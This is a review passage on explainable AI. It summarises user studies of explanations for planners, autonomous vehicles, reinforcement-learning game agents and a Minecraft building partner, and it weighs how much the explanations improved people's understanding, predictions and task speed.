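Suppose the current plan includes the match but not dinner. If the parent asks why dinner is missing, the planner uses the unsolvable subset to answer that dinner conflicts with the match. If the parent asks how to fit dinner in, the planner uses the correction sets to answer that the match would have to be cancelled. A parent who values the match at 3 points, dinner at 2 and shopping at 1 would keep the match and shopping, for a total of 4.

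The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals. The main task in the group's experiment had 19 goals, which produced 224 conflicts and 313 possible corrections. Each conflict is a true statement about the problem, but no user could read them all, so the system has to choose which to show.

### Explaining a vehicle by its purpose

A contrastive answer may name an obstacle, such as the car in the right-hand lane, or a goal. People often choose the goal. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to write about short animations of traffic seen from above. Each person watched seven of 14 scenes, in which a blue car might slow down at a blocked view or cut across a motorway to reach an exit. For each scene, they answered four prompts:

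- describe what the car did
- explain why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal
- explain how the scene influenced it
- describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations, leaving out the plain descriptions. For a car that stopped at a crossing, a purpose explanation might be "It stopped to keep the pedestrians safe." A counterfactual explanation, which describes how things could have gone differently, might be "It would have driven on if the crossing had been empty."

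Raters preferred explanations written for the purpose and influence prompts to those written for the counterfactual prompts, though the average difference was small. Whichever prompt a writer had answered, how much the explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions predicted a high rating better than mentions of other road users, road layout or traffic laws. Writers also mentioned purpose without being asked to, using phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to" in 38 percent of the plain descriptions. Half the writers believed that the car was self-driving and half that it was an ordinary car, but this made no significant difference to the ratings or to how much purpose the raters saw in the explanations.

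Knowing a car's goal can help people predict what it will do. If a car is heading for an exit and one gap in the traffic closes, an observer can expect it to look for another. But knowing the goal helps little in predicting when the car will make errors, since a car whose goal is to protect pedestrians may still fail to detect one in the dark.

Gyevnar and colleagues collected only ratings and did not test whether purpose explanations improve prediction. They cite earlier research in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict the decisions of simpler systems, such as a program that judges whether a driver is over the alcohol limit.

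### How much the answers helped

In their second study, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answering people's questions improves their understanding. They divided 83 new participants into four groups and showed them all six clips of crashes and near-crashes. One group got no explanation. The other three got a written account of each incident from the car's point of view, a chance to question a language model that had the expert notes, or both. Participants took a quiz on each incident and, at the end, a 26-question quiz on self-driving cars in general.

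| Group | Median score, incidents | Median score, self-driving cars in general |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56.7 | 64 |
| Questions only | 58.3 | 64 |
| Written account only | 65.1 | 64 |
| Written account and questions | 65.1 | 68 |

Both groups that read the written account did significantly better on the incident quiz than the group with no explanation. Being able to ask questions made no significant difference, either alone or in addition to the account (p = 0.47 for both). In their abstract, the researchers attribute the improvement to interactive text explanations, but most of it seems to have come from the written account. On the general quiz, the group that could read the account and ask questions scored highest, but not significantly higher than the group with no explanation (p = 0.085).

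One reason is that people did not ask about what the quiz covered. Only 42 percent of questions in the questions-only group were about the incident itself. The language model, an early one from the GPT-3 family, answered 95 percent of questions about the incidents correctly. It answered other questions correctly 61 percent of the time in the questions-only group and 48 percent of the time in the group that also had the account. A current model would probably know more about self-driving cars in general, but the car's developer would still need to supply facts about that particular car.

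The quiz also favoured the written account, because the researchers drew both from the same expert notes. Its questions covered what had happened, so nobody had to predict what the car would do next. Because people had actually been driving, the explanations sometimes described a human lapse as the car's. One of the language model's replies, for example, gave the car's inattention as the cause of a near-crash. The study is therefore better evidence of how people understand an account of an accident than of how they learn a vehicle's policy.

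The clips may even have misled people. Just after watching six crashes and near-crashes, every participant answered that autonomous vehicles cannot recognise another vehicle stopped in front of them, though they can. Showing people an agent's failures but none of its ordinary successes can harm their calibration.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether conversation improves the result of a task. They gave 131 online participants 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, with a bonus for choosing the most valuable combination of activities. All of them could ask about conflicts between goals. 65 participants picked questions from a fixed list and got templated answers. The other 66 could type their own questions or click on suggested ones, and a language model translated between them and the planning software, which still worked out the conflicts.

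| Measure | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average best plan score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who found the best plan | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

Plan scores did not differ significantly between the language model group and the template group. People with the language model asked half as many questions, partly because one typed question, such as whether any other goals would fit, could trigger several queries to the planner. They also rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Within the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), which was not true of the template group. However, keener participants may have both asked more and planned better. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had already found that explanations of conflicts helped.

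In both projects, people found it hard to come up with questions, and an empty text box is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Pilot users of the planner asked few questions, within a narrow range, so the researchers added suggested questions, which made up 62 percent of those asked in the language-model group.

### What teammates tell each other

Partners in urgent work have less time to type than passengers and planners, and they ask for explanations differently. *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024) studied all-human teams to learn what a robot teammate would have to explain. In a simulated emergency, teams of two to four people had 20 minutes to find dangerous objects and carry them to a goal area. Some objects were too heavy for one person. Each person also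 had a sensor for detecting danger, but the sensors could be wrong and varied in accuracy, so comparing readings over the text chat helped.

The 20 sessions produced 2,607 messages, and four researchers labelled 1,000 of them. They conclude that most explanation-related messages sought clarification of decisions or actions, but the labels support a narrower claim because the clarification category included statements as well as questions. The most common message in that category was a sensor report that people could send by pressing a button. Messages about what someone was doing, or about an object's features, were also frequent. At least three of the four researchers agreed on a label for 61 percent of the messages, but never on the label "why".

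People gave their reasons in the form of data. Teammates who read that an object is dangerous with a probability of 72.5 percent can tell why the sender wants to move it. A robot in such a team would probably be more useful if it reported its readings and current task without waiting to be asked why.

Teams that sent more messages collected fewer objects (r = −0.28), but a larger share of what they collected was dangerous (r = 0.30). This makes sense if typing takes time and comparing sensors prevents wasted trips. But with only 20 sessions, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

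### Designers' lists of information

Researchers have also listed what people ought to know about an agent, and the National Academies committee combined several of these lists into one for human-AI teams. It covers what the system is doing now, its goals, plans and progress, the data it is using and the reasons for its behaviour. It also covers the system's limits, how it might err, how confident it is and what it predicts will happen next. For teams, the committee adds who is doing which task and how well each partner can do it.

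Much of the committee's list overlaps with what passengers asked, and its items about tasks match the rescue teams' messages about what each person was doing. The clearest difference is that the list includes confidence, while none of the five groups of passenger questions was about how sure the car was. The committee's discussion of its list does not mention injuries, damage or evidence after an accident, which were prominent in the passengers' largest group of questions. Passengers also used questions to object, and some asked the car to slow down or pull over, so a display that only explains the car's decisions does not satisfy passengers who want to change them.

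Graduate students who had to decide whether to follow a system's advice did ask about its confidence. In *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, Vorm had students of human-computer interaction write questions for five imaginary recommendation systems, including one that suggested treatments to doctors. They gave the highest priority to each system's data, logic and confidence, and they also wanted to know when it had been wrong before. They may have asked about these things because of their training, or because they had to accept or reject the advice. The passengers had neither the training nor the choice, so comparing the two studies cannot show which explanation is right.

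Information that passengers don't ask for can still be useful. The committee describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) in which people received suggestions from an agent and judged which to follow. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct acceptances by 11 percent and correct rejections by 12 percent. Adding its uncertainty as well raised correct acceptances by another 2 percent and correct rejections by another 14 percent. Knowing how unsure an agent is seems to help most when the agent is wrong. The committee still considers it unsettled which items on its list are most valuable to show people while they work.

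### Explanations that nobody asks for

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, object that designers assume people want explanations. They apply Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people seek information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. People often misjudge all three. For example, someone may skip a financial assistant's list of limitations because reading it would make them anxious. Someone else may keep asking why a forecast is bad, even though they can do nothing about it. An agent that explains every step of a long task may give its user so much to read that they have too little time to do the work.

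The paper contains no new data, but other studies support part of the objection. Passengers had little to ask after uneventful drives, even though the researchers had invited questions. Half of the conversations with the planner's language model ended after one question and one answer. *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people connected the cables of a simulated computer network while an AI teammate configured the devices. They rated the teammate as more trustworthy and competent when it explained less. Later design sessions with 12 of the participants suggested that what teammates want explained, and when, depends on what the team needs to know at that point.

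A lack of questions is weak evidence that people already know enough. The car owners whom Carney and colleagues followed grew more confident without learning much more, and a confident driver has little reason to ask. Beretta and Rinzivillo similarly point out that people who think they understand a system, or who trust it because it usually works, may skip the explanation that would correct them. In the second driving study, the written account helped because it supplied facts that people had not thought to ask about.

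The objection is therefore strongest against long explanations at every step, and weaker against brief, unrequested information about an agent's limits. For instance, a car could warn its passengers that low sun is interfering with its lidar, then wait until the end of the drive to explain how lidar works to anyone who asks.

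## A game-playing agent explained to people without AI training

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, presented in July 2019, reports a laboratory experiment at Oregon State University that tested how well people understood a game-playing agent. The passengers and planners chose their own questions, but here the researchers chose the explanations and gave different ones to different groups. The agent played a small purpose-built game and was far simpler than today's agents. The experiment is still useful because the same people had to describe how the agent made decisions and predict its next move, and an explanation that helped with the first task did not reliably help with the second.

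### The game and its players

The researchers recruited 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Many participants were still familiar with technology and games, as 63 were in engineering and 97 had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games, in which players command armies without taking turns.

At each decision point, the agent had to attack an object in one of the map's four quadrants. The objects included forts, tanks, towns and cities, and each was either an enemy or a friend. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged. Its first attack, for example, earned 21 points for damaging an enemy and another 100 for destroying it. After destroying something, the agent moved to a new map with its remaining health.

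All participants saw the same 14 decision points. At each one, they looked at the map, predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, depending on their group. To predict the next move, they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new situation, as someone working with an agent would. At the end of the session, they described the agent's method in their own words.

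### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

The reward bars came from reward decomposition, which has to be built into the agent's training. An ordinary agent receives a single number as its reward after each action. This agent received six, one for damage and one for destruction in each of three categories: enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

A separate neural network learned a Q-value for each type. If c stands for a type of reward, the total Q-value of taking action a in state s is the sum of these parts:

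Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

As in the maze example, the agent takes the action with the highest total. This total is the same whether one adds up the expected rewards turn by turn or type by type.

Later rewards count for less. This agent had a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward one turn ahead counted for 90 percent of its value. Suppose it can attack a weak enemy fort or a strong one. Attacking the weak fort would destroy it at once, earning 20 points for damage and 100 for destruction, but the agent expects to lose 50 points on the next map through damage to friendly forts. That loss counts as 0.9 × 50 = 45. Attacking the strong fort would earn 40 points now and 40 next turn, and the second 40 counts as 36.

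| Action | Enemy fort damaged | Enemy fort destroyed | Friendly fort damaged | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the weak fort | +20 | +100 | −45 | 75 |
| Attack the strong fort | +76 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

The agent attacks the strong fort. The weak fort offers many more points, but the expected harm to friends cancels out that advantage. If the expected loss from that harm fell from 50 points to 40, the weak fort's total would rise to 84 and the agent would attack it instead.

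### Altering the game to see what matters

The bars show the values the agent's networks produce. A saliency map is a heat map of the inputs that most affect those values. To make one, the researchers gave a network the true state of the game, changed one property of an object, ran the network again and subtracted one result from the other. The bigger the difference, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

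They used five kinds of alteration:

- removing a tank
- turning a friend into an enemy, or the reverse
- turning a big object into a small one, or the reverse
- turning a city into a fort, or the reverse
- changing an object's health by 30 percent.

For example, if changing a fort's health raises one reward bar from 20 to 35, but turning the fort into a city raises it only to 21, the fort will be bright on the health map and dim on the city/fort map. Many saliency methods alter individual pixels, but a player can more easily interpret a change to a whole object. The brightness doesn't show whether lower health makes the agent more or less likely to attack.

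Each bar had its own set of maps. With four possible targets and six types of reward, a single decision could have 24 bars and 120 maps.

### Sound, complete and not overwhelming

The researchers based their design on four principles that Todd Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2015 for explaining AI to non-experts. An explanation should be iterative, so that people can learn from it over repeated use. It should also be sound and complete, and should not overwhelm them.

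A sound explanation contains nothing false, and a complete one covers the whole system. In the example above, "the agent attacked the strong fort because it expected to damage it" is sound but leaves out the decisive reason. "The agent always attacks strong forts" is easy to remember and may give correct predictions for a while, but it is unsound. The full table is sound and more complete, but it takes longer to read.

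According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, the explanations were sound because the researchers did not simplify them, and complete because the screen represented all of the agent's inputs and outputs. This completeness is narrow, because the screen did not show how the agent had learned its values, and training caused the agent's strangest trait.

### Better descriptions

The researchers scored each description mainly on four basic ideas about the agent, with small bonuses for subtle points and small deductions for errors. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Neither the bars alone nor the maps alone significantly improved scores over no explanation. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored significantly higher than people who had not (p = 0.012), but the same comparison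 for maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

People noticed different things depending on what they had seen. Of the 46 who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. This is not very surprising, because the tutorial had explained that the bars showed the score the agent expected. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen the maps, but a 10 to 5 split could easily be due to chance.

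In the most impressive discovery, eight people realised that the agent overestimated its losses from harming friends. All eight had seen the bars, which often showed large expected losses from harming friends, even for attacks on enemies. Yet the trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option.

This expected loss came from the way the agent learned. To explore the game during training, it chose 90 percent of its actions at random at first and 10 percent by the end, and a random attack could hit a friend. Its learning method, SARSA, includes these random actions when estimating future points. After training, the agent stopped exploring, but its Q-values still allowed for accidents that would no longer happen. In the fort example, the expected loss of 50 points could be an error of this kind. If so, the weak fort is worth 120 points, and the agent is making the wrong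 choice.

The top-scoring participant, who had both explanations, noticed this fear and concluded that by the third decision point the agent gave its own destruction a positive value, because if it survived with low health it might be able to attack only friends. This insight could help a developer find a bug. But only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars noticed the fear at all, so a plain-language warning would have reached many more of them.

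### Predictions that depended on the situation

No group became better at predicting the agent over the 14 decision points. Because everyone saw them in the same order, harder decisions later on could have hidden some learning. The differences between the groups are more informative, and they changed from one situation to another:

| Situation | Decision points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The obvious guess was usually right | 2, 3, 5, 13 | At least 75 percent of people without an explanation predicted correctly |
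| The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | 10, 12 | No group did better than chance (25 percent) |
| The agent attacked an enemy elsewhere and did not protect a friend | 4 | No group did better than chance |
| People with both explanations had too much to consider | 6, 9, 11 | They did worst, and people without an explanation did best |

At decision point 4, most people expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, because the tank was weak or because it threatened a friend, but the agent attacked a fort. Only 19 people predicted this. About two-thirds of them had seen the bars, which helped some of them work out that a fort was worth more points than a tank. At decision point 10, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong. They seem to have needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

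Decision point 6 shows how extra information can hurt predictions. The agent attacked the enemy with the least health, and someone without an explanation could predict this by assuming it would attack the weakest enemy. One person who had both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, whether each object was a friend, and a supposed preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong quadrant. Averaging the results across all 14 decision points would hide both this harm and the help that people got at other points.

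People with both explanations also took longer at every decision point than the control group's time plus the extra time that maps and bars each added on their own. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. In a longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) distinguish between the useful effort of learning from an explanation and the wasted effort of working out which part of it is relevant. Comparing bars with maps probably required a lot of wasted effort.

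A person can also understand every factor in an agent's decision without being able to predict what it will choose. "It maximises its future score and tries not to harm its friends" is a good description of the agent, but it fits both attacks in the fort example. To predict which attack the agent will choose, a person has to know roughly how many points it expects to lose by harming friends.

The researchers suggest offering explanations on demand, to avoid distracting people who can already predict the agent. But many of the people who were wrong at decision point 4 had a sensible reason for their answer, so they might not have known they needed help.

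### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

Shorter explanations did improve prediction in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020). The agent played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II reduced to four actions, such as building supply depots or barracks. Its causal explanations described how an action would lead to the agent's goal.

The researchers first drew a graph by hand of which things in the game influence which others. For example, supply depots and barracks allow a larger army, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. Each arrow in the graph belonged to one of the agent's actions. During training, software estimated how strongly each action affected the things its arrows pointed to.

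To answer a "why" question, the software followed the arrows from the action to the goal and reported only the first and last steps. For a "why not" question, it worked out what conditions would have made the other action best and reported how the actual situation differed. Suppose someone asked why the agent had built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent had one depot, and barracks would have been the better choice if it had three. The software would answer that the agent was adding depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

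The 120 online participants watched five clips and could ask such questions about each. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| A variable that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

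The causal group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006). Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the scores overstate how well the group without explanations did. The causal group answered about 5.5 of the eight questions correctly, and the group without explanations about 4.2. Adding detail brought no benefit, and the detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097). None of the explanations had a significant effect on trust.

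The task was also easier than the one in Oregon. Anderson and colleagues point out that their participants could choose any action open to the agent, whereas the StarCraft participants chose from a short list. The StarCraft agent was also very regular. A simple model based on the causal graph predicted 94.7 percent of its actions. In half of the test clips, the agent's reasons followed a pattern that participants had already seen explained, and participants did slightly worse on the other half. This is good evidence that brief causal explanations help people predict a regular agent in fairly familiar situations, but it doesn't show that they would have improved the predictions at decision points 4 and 10.

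People's own explanations also tend to look further ahead than these did. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people wrote 240 explanations of a StarCraft agent's behaviour. Most referred to a later action that the current one would enable, such as building barracks in order to train soldiers. In a study of 90 people, software explanations that included these later actions got better results than two simpler kinds. This fits the Ms. Pac-Man test by Towers and colleagues, in which people identified an agent's goal most often when they could see what it did next in a similar situation.

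### Altered images in Pacman

A counterfactual explanation can also be a picture. Suppose Pacman takes a long route to a pill, and a viewer can't tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the short route. If the viewer then sees the same screen without the ghost and learns that the agent would now take the short route, they can infer that the ghost was probably the reason for the long one.

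Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, trained an image generator to change a game screen as little as possible while making the agent take a different action. Participants saw five moments from each of three agents, which had learned to pursue blue ghosts, eat power pills or stay alive. They then tried to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent. People who saw the altered screens scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 0.8 for people who saw only the original screens (p = 0.001).

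This understanding did not help them choose between agents. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they picked the agent that would score more points or survive longer. An aggressive agent can earn large rewards in this game by eating ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more. The images didn't make people more satisfied either.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people in the group with the altered images and nobody in the group without images. One reason for exclusion was not looking at any of the altered images, which could apply only to the first group. The people who remained in that group may therefore have been more attentive than those in the other group.

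Many of the images also failed in computer tests, where only 46 to 59 percent of them made the Pacman agents take the intended action. People still learned something about which objects mattered, so an explanation can help them understand an agent's strategy even if it is wrong about a single decision. Relying on such explanations would be risky where one wrong prediction could do serious harm.

Saliency maps have done less well in Pacman. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar test. People in that study earned 37 percent of the points with saliency maps, no better than with selected screens alone. In another study, people earned 60 percent with reward decomposition, slightly more than with the altered images, but the agents differed. Reward decomposition also works only if designers build it in. Towers and colleagues found that, for each of their four agents, people with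 saliency maps most often picked a wrong goal. They suggest that people and neural networks may rely on different features to identify a goal, so a bright spot misleads people.

### Newer tests of prediction

How an explanation is written can matter as much as its content. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people watched an agent in a simulated search and rescue mission, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Software built a decision tree that imitated the agent, extracted the rules behind the agent's current action and passed them to a language model, which wrote the explanation.

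The odds of a correct prediction (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were about four times as high with these explanations as without any. People predicted about as well with them as with explanations written by a human expert, and much more accurately than with a fixed template that listed the same rules, so they needed the rules in readable prose. However, they could not reliably tell when an explanation contained false details. The agents in these tests followed hand-written strategies, so the result may not hold for agents that learned theirs.

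*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) tested explanations of the learned policies of robots that worked together. Each robot followed its own policy and saw only its immediate surroundings, so the order of tasks could vary between missions. The software that generated the explanations compared many simulated missions to separate what must happen from what may happen. For example, an explanation might be that robots 2 and 4 can do task C only after task A, and that task B may also have to come first.

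With these explanations, 21 people answered significantly more prediction questions correctly than with a simpler method that explained each robot separately and merged the results. This held for questions about when the robots would do a task, why they would not do it and what they would do next. The differences were very large, but flaws in the simpler method may partly explain them, since it could omit shared requirements or include irrelevant ones. Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so the study didn't measure how much the explanations helped compared with only watching the robots.

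In a separate study of policy summaries, Boggess and colleagues found that 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older flowcharts. The participants rated the new summaries higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. The researchers think people may have liked the flowcharts because they were familiar.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) report the most recent and smallest test in *CausalXRL*. They object that the causal method used in StarCraft II needs a hand-drawn graph and becomes trivial when an agent commands many units. For example, an arrow showing that attacking units harm the enemy's base adds little to what anyone can see by watching. Their software instead learns from recorded games how the numbers of different units affect one another, and draws a graph for the current situation.

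Eight experienced strategy-game players predicted what would happen a few steps later in a similar game, MicroRTS. They got all eight answers right with the graphs. Without the graphs, they got four of eight right, though they could look back at earlier moments and see scores for how much each feature mattered. With so few answers, the result is only suggestive, and Zhang and colleagues present it that way. Despite their extensive task expertise, the players needed some help. One saw two arrows showing that two types of unit each reduced the number of the other, and thought this was a contradiction. The experimenter had to explain that the arrows showed a trade-off, in which producing more of one type meant producing fewer of the other.

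## A Minecraft building partner that explains itself during the work

The people who predicted the game agents' moves only had to watch and think. Someone working beside an agent also has a job to do, and reading explanations takes time away from it. Paleja and colleagues studied this tradeoff with an agent that helped people build a house in the video game Minecraft. One experiment tested what explanations taught people about the agent, and the other tested whether teams finished the house sooner with explanations.

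### The house and the agent's decision trees

Minecraft players chop wood and mine stone, craft these into planks or tools, and build by placing blocks. The house in the experiments had four levels and 89 parts. The person and the agent could both gather materials and craft, but only the person could place blocks. They shared supplies through a chest, where the agent left whatever it did not need. The person could not send the agent messages, but could see its view of the world next to their own.

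In this arrangement, the builder benefits from predicting the agent's actions correctly. A builder who doesn't expect the agent to bring cobblestone may stop laying planks to mine stone that is already on its way.

The agent's policy had two levels. The upper level inferred what the person was doing, such as building or mining, and the lower level used that inference to choose the agent's next action. Each level was a decision tree with two tests in a row and four possible outcomes. The upper tree never changed, but the agent switched to a new lower tree in each of five phases of the building work. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them in a pilot study with 30 people to make the agent a helpful partner.

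An invented lower tree shows how such a policy works:

| Is the person building? | Second test | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The chest holds fewer than six cobblestones | Mine cobblestone |
| Yes | The chest holds six or more | Mine andesite, another stone |
| No | The agent has an axe | Chop birch wood |
| No | The agent has no axe | Craft an axe |

Paleja and colleagues compared three displays. One gave no explanation. Another gave a short status phrase taken from the end of the active branch, such as "mining cobblestone". The third showed the whole tree and highlighted the active branch. Both the phrase and the tree show what the agent is doing now, but someone who reads the tree can also work out that the agent will switch to andesite once the chest holds six cobblestones, and that it will start on wood if they stop building.

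### What people learned by watching

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Play stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions on the three levels of situation awareness. Perception questions asked, for example, how much wood was in the chest. Understanding questions asked whether the agent took that wood into account, or whether it could craft an axe under its current strategy. Projection questions asked what the agent would do next, or what the person could do to make it chop wood.

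| Level of awareness | Status phrase compared with no explanation | Full tree compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Understanding | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | No significant gain reported | Better (p < 0.05) |

Everyone could already see both players' screens, which is probably why perception did not improve. The tree also produced better understanding than the phrase did (p < 0.05), according to the supplement to *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*.

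Paleja and colleagues plot the scores and report significance tests, which give a rough idea of the size of the gains. For understanding, the tests imply a Kendall's W of about 0.36. This statistic is 0 when people's scores rank the three displays in no consistent order and 1 when everyone's scores rank them in the same order. For projection, the choice of display accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in scores, after adjusting for differences between people. So the explanations improved understanding fairly consistently, but the gain in prediction was modest.

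Even these gains may overstate how well people would understand an agent during real work. The participants only had to watch, so they could study the tree for as long as it was on the screen. Many understanding questions were also about facts printed in the tree, such as which inputs the agent used. Participants could answer those by reading and remembering the display, which is easier than applying it to a new situation.

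### What happened when people had to build

In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 worked with the agent. Each had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They first built the whole house alone while the agent stood still, then built it three more times with the agent's help, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them that they would meet three different agents, but all three ran the same program. The researchers measured performance by how long the team took to finish.

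Half of the participants saw explanations of only the policy's lower level, which chose the agent's actions. The other half also saw explanations of the upper level, which inferred what the participant was doing.

Paleja and colleagues noticed two clusters in the times for the solo Minecraft build and labelled the 17 people in the faster one experts and the 13 in the slower one novices. The labels therefore reflect expertise at the task. The survey before the experiment covered demographics, personality and experience with games, but the researchers report no measure of AI background, so a machine-learning engineer who built slowly would have counted as a novice. Even the novices knew the controls, because the researchers had screened out people who didn't.

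Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. This is unlikely to be because they couldn't read the tree, since its tutorial included questions to check that they could.

Experts took longer with explanations than without them, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. This comparison seems to combine the phrase and the tree, so it does not establish that the phrase alone slowed them down. Experts were also slower when the display included the agent's inference about what they were doing than when it covered only the agent's choice of action. Novices showed no significant difference between those two versions.

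Across the two experiments, the tree was the only display that significantly improved people's projections, yet it did not make either group of builders faster. The status phrase helped novices finish sooner without a reported gain in projection. Perhaps a slow builder mostly needs to know what the agent is currently fetching to avoid fetching the same thing.

People felt closer to the agent with the tree than to the agent that gave no explanation, and they rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate. Experts and novices gave similar ratings. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the tree for everyone, although novices were faster with the phrase and experts were faster with no explanation.

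### When reading costs more than it saves

Paleja and colleagues think that the explanations competed with the building work for people's attention. A simple calculation shows how this could produce their results. Suppose a builder looks at the display g times for c seconds each. The explanation prevents k mistakes, each of which would have wasted w seconds. It saves time only if

k × w > g × c

Take a mistake that wastes 15 seconds, such as a trip to mine stone that the agent is already bringing, and a builder who checks the display 40 times. With invented but plausible numbers for the rest, the results might be:

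| Builder and display | Time spent reading | Mistakes prevented | Time saved by preventing them | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, status phrase | 40 × 2 = 80 seconds | 8 | 120 seconds | 40 seconds faster |
| Novice, full tree | 40 × 4 = 160 seconds | 9 | 135 seconds | 25 seconds slower |
| Expert, status phrase | 40 × 2 = 80 seconds | 3 | 45 seconds | 35 seconds slower |

Novices predict the agent best with the tree but finish sooner with the phrase, because the extra reading takes more time than one more correct prediction saves. Experts would have made few mistakes anyway, and Paleja and colleagues suggest that this explains the experts' slower times. They had programmed the agent to be cooperative, so an experienced player might already have expected most of what it did. The display of the agent's inference about the person also fits this account, since a skilled builder gains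 little from reading that they are building.

A reader who has memorised one of the lower trees also has to start again each time the agent moves to its next phase, and the house takes five phases to build.

This account is still a hypothesis. The researchers report no measurements of where people looked, and they did not test awareness during the building experiment, so nobody knows whether the experts predicted the agent well without help. The standard workload questionnaire showed no significant differences between the displays, so the claim that the tree overloaded novices is based on their building times. The groups were also small, with 13 novices and 17 experts, and the researchers divided participants into them after seeing the data.

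If attention is the cause, live explanations should do the most harm when the work never pauses, the agent is easy to predict and mistakes matter little. They should help when a single wrong prediction can do serious damage. In the aircraft mission, for example, losing the agent was a serious setback, so a few seconds spent reading a warning about its health could well be worthwhile. A shorter explanation takes less time to read in any of these jobs, but Paleja and colleagues did not vary the size of the tree, so their study does not show how short an explanation needs to be.

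### Layers of transparency in military work

Military researchers have developed a standard way to decide what a live display should contain. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the model in 2014 and called it Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. It sorts information about an agent into three layers that match the three levels of awareness:

- what the agent is doing and trying to achieve
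- why it is doing this, including its reasoning and the constraints on it
- what it expects to happen next, and how uncertain that is.

Daronnat et al. (2022) describe the aim as helping people calibrate their trust better by showing them more of an agent's inner workings in a simplified form. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) make a similar distinction between a transparent robot, which reports what it is doing, and an explainable one, which also reports why. They warn that explainability sounds better but can lead to information overload.

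The status phrase in Minecraft belongs to SAT's first layer and the decision tree mainly to its second. Neither display included the third. A person could use the tree to predict the agent's next action, but had to work through the tests and keep track of the chest. A third-layer display would have stated the prediction directly, perhaps as "switching to andesite after two more cobblestones". That would take about as long to read as a status phrase, so it might have given builders the benefit of the tree with less effort. Paleja and colleagues did not test such a display.

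SAT studies often use a different kind of task, in which people respond to an agent's proposals. This difference may explain why fuller displays have done better in those studies. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes six such studies, about a third of its total. In two, people defended a base with unmanned land, air and sea vehicles. An agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the person had to choose the best one. In another, an air traffic controller had to accept or reject the agent's advice on keeping aircraft apart.

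People in these studies mainly judge the agent's proposals, so reading its reasons is part of the work. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, for example, showing an agent's reasoning and uncertainty helped people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones. A Minecraft builder has no proposal to judge and has to look away from the house to read. Results from a command post therefore don't transfer easily to someone who is busy building.

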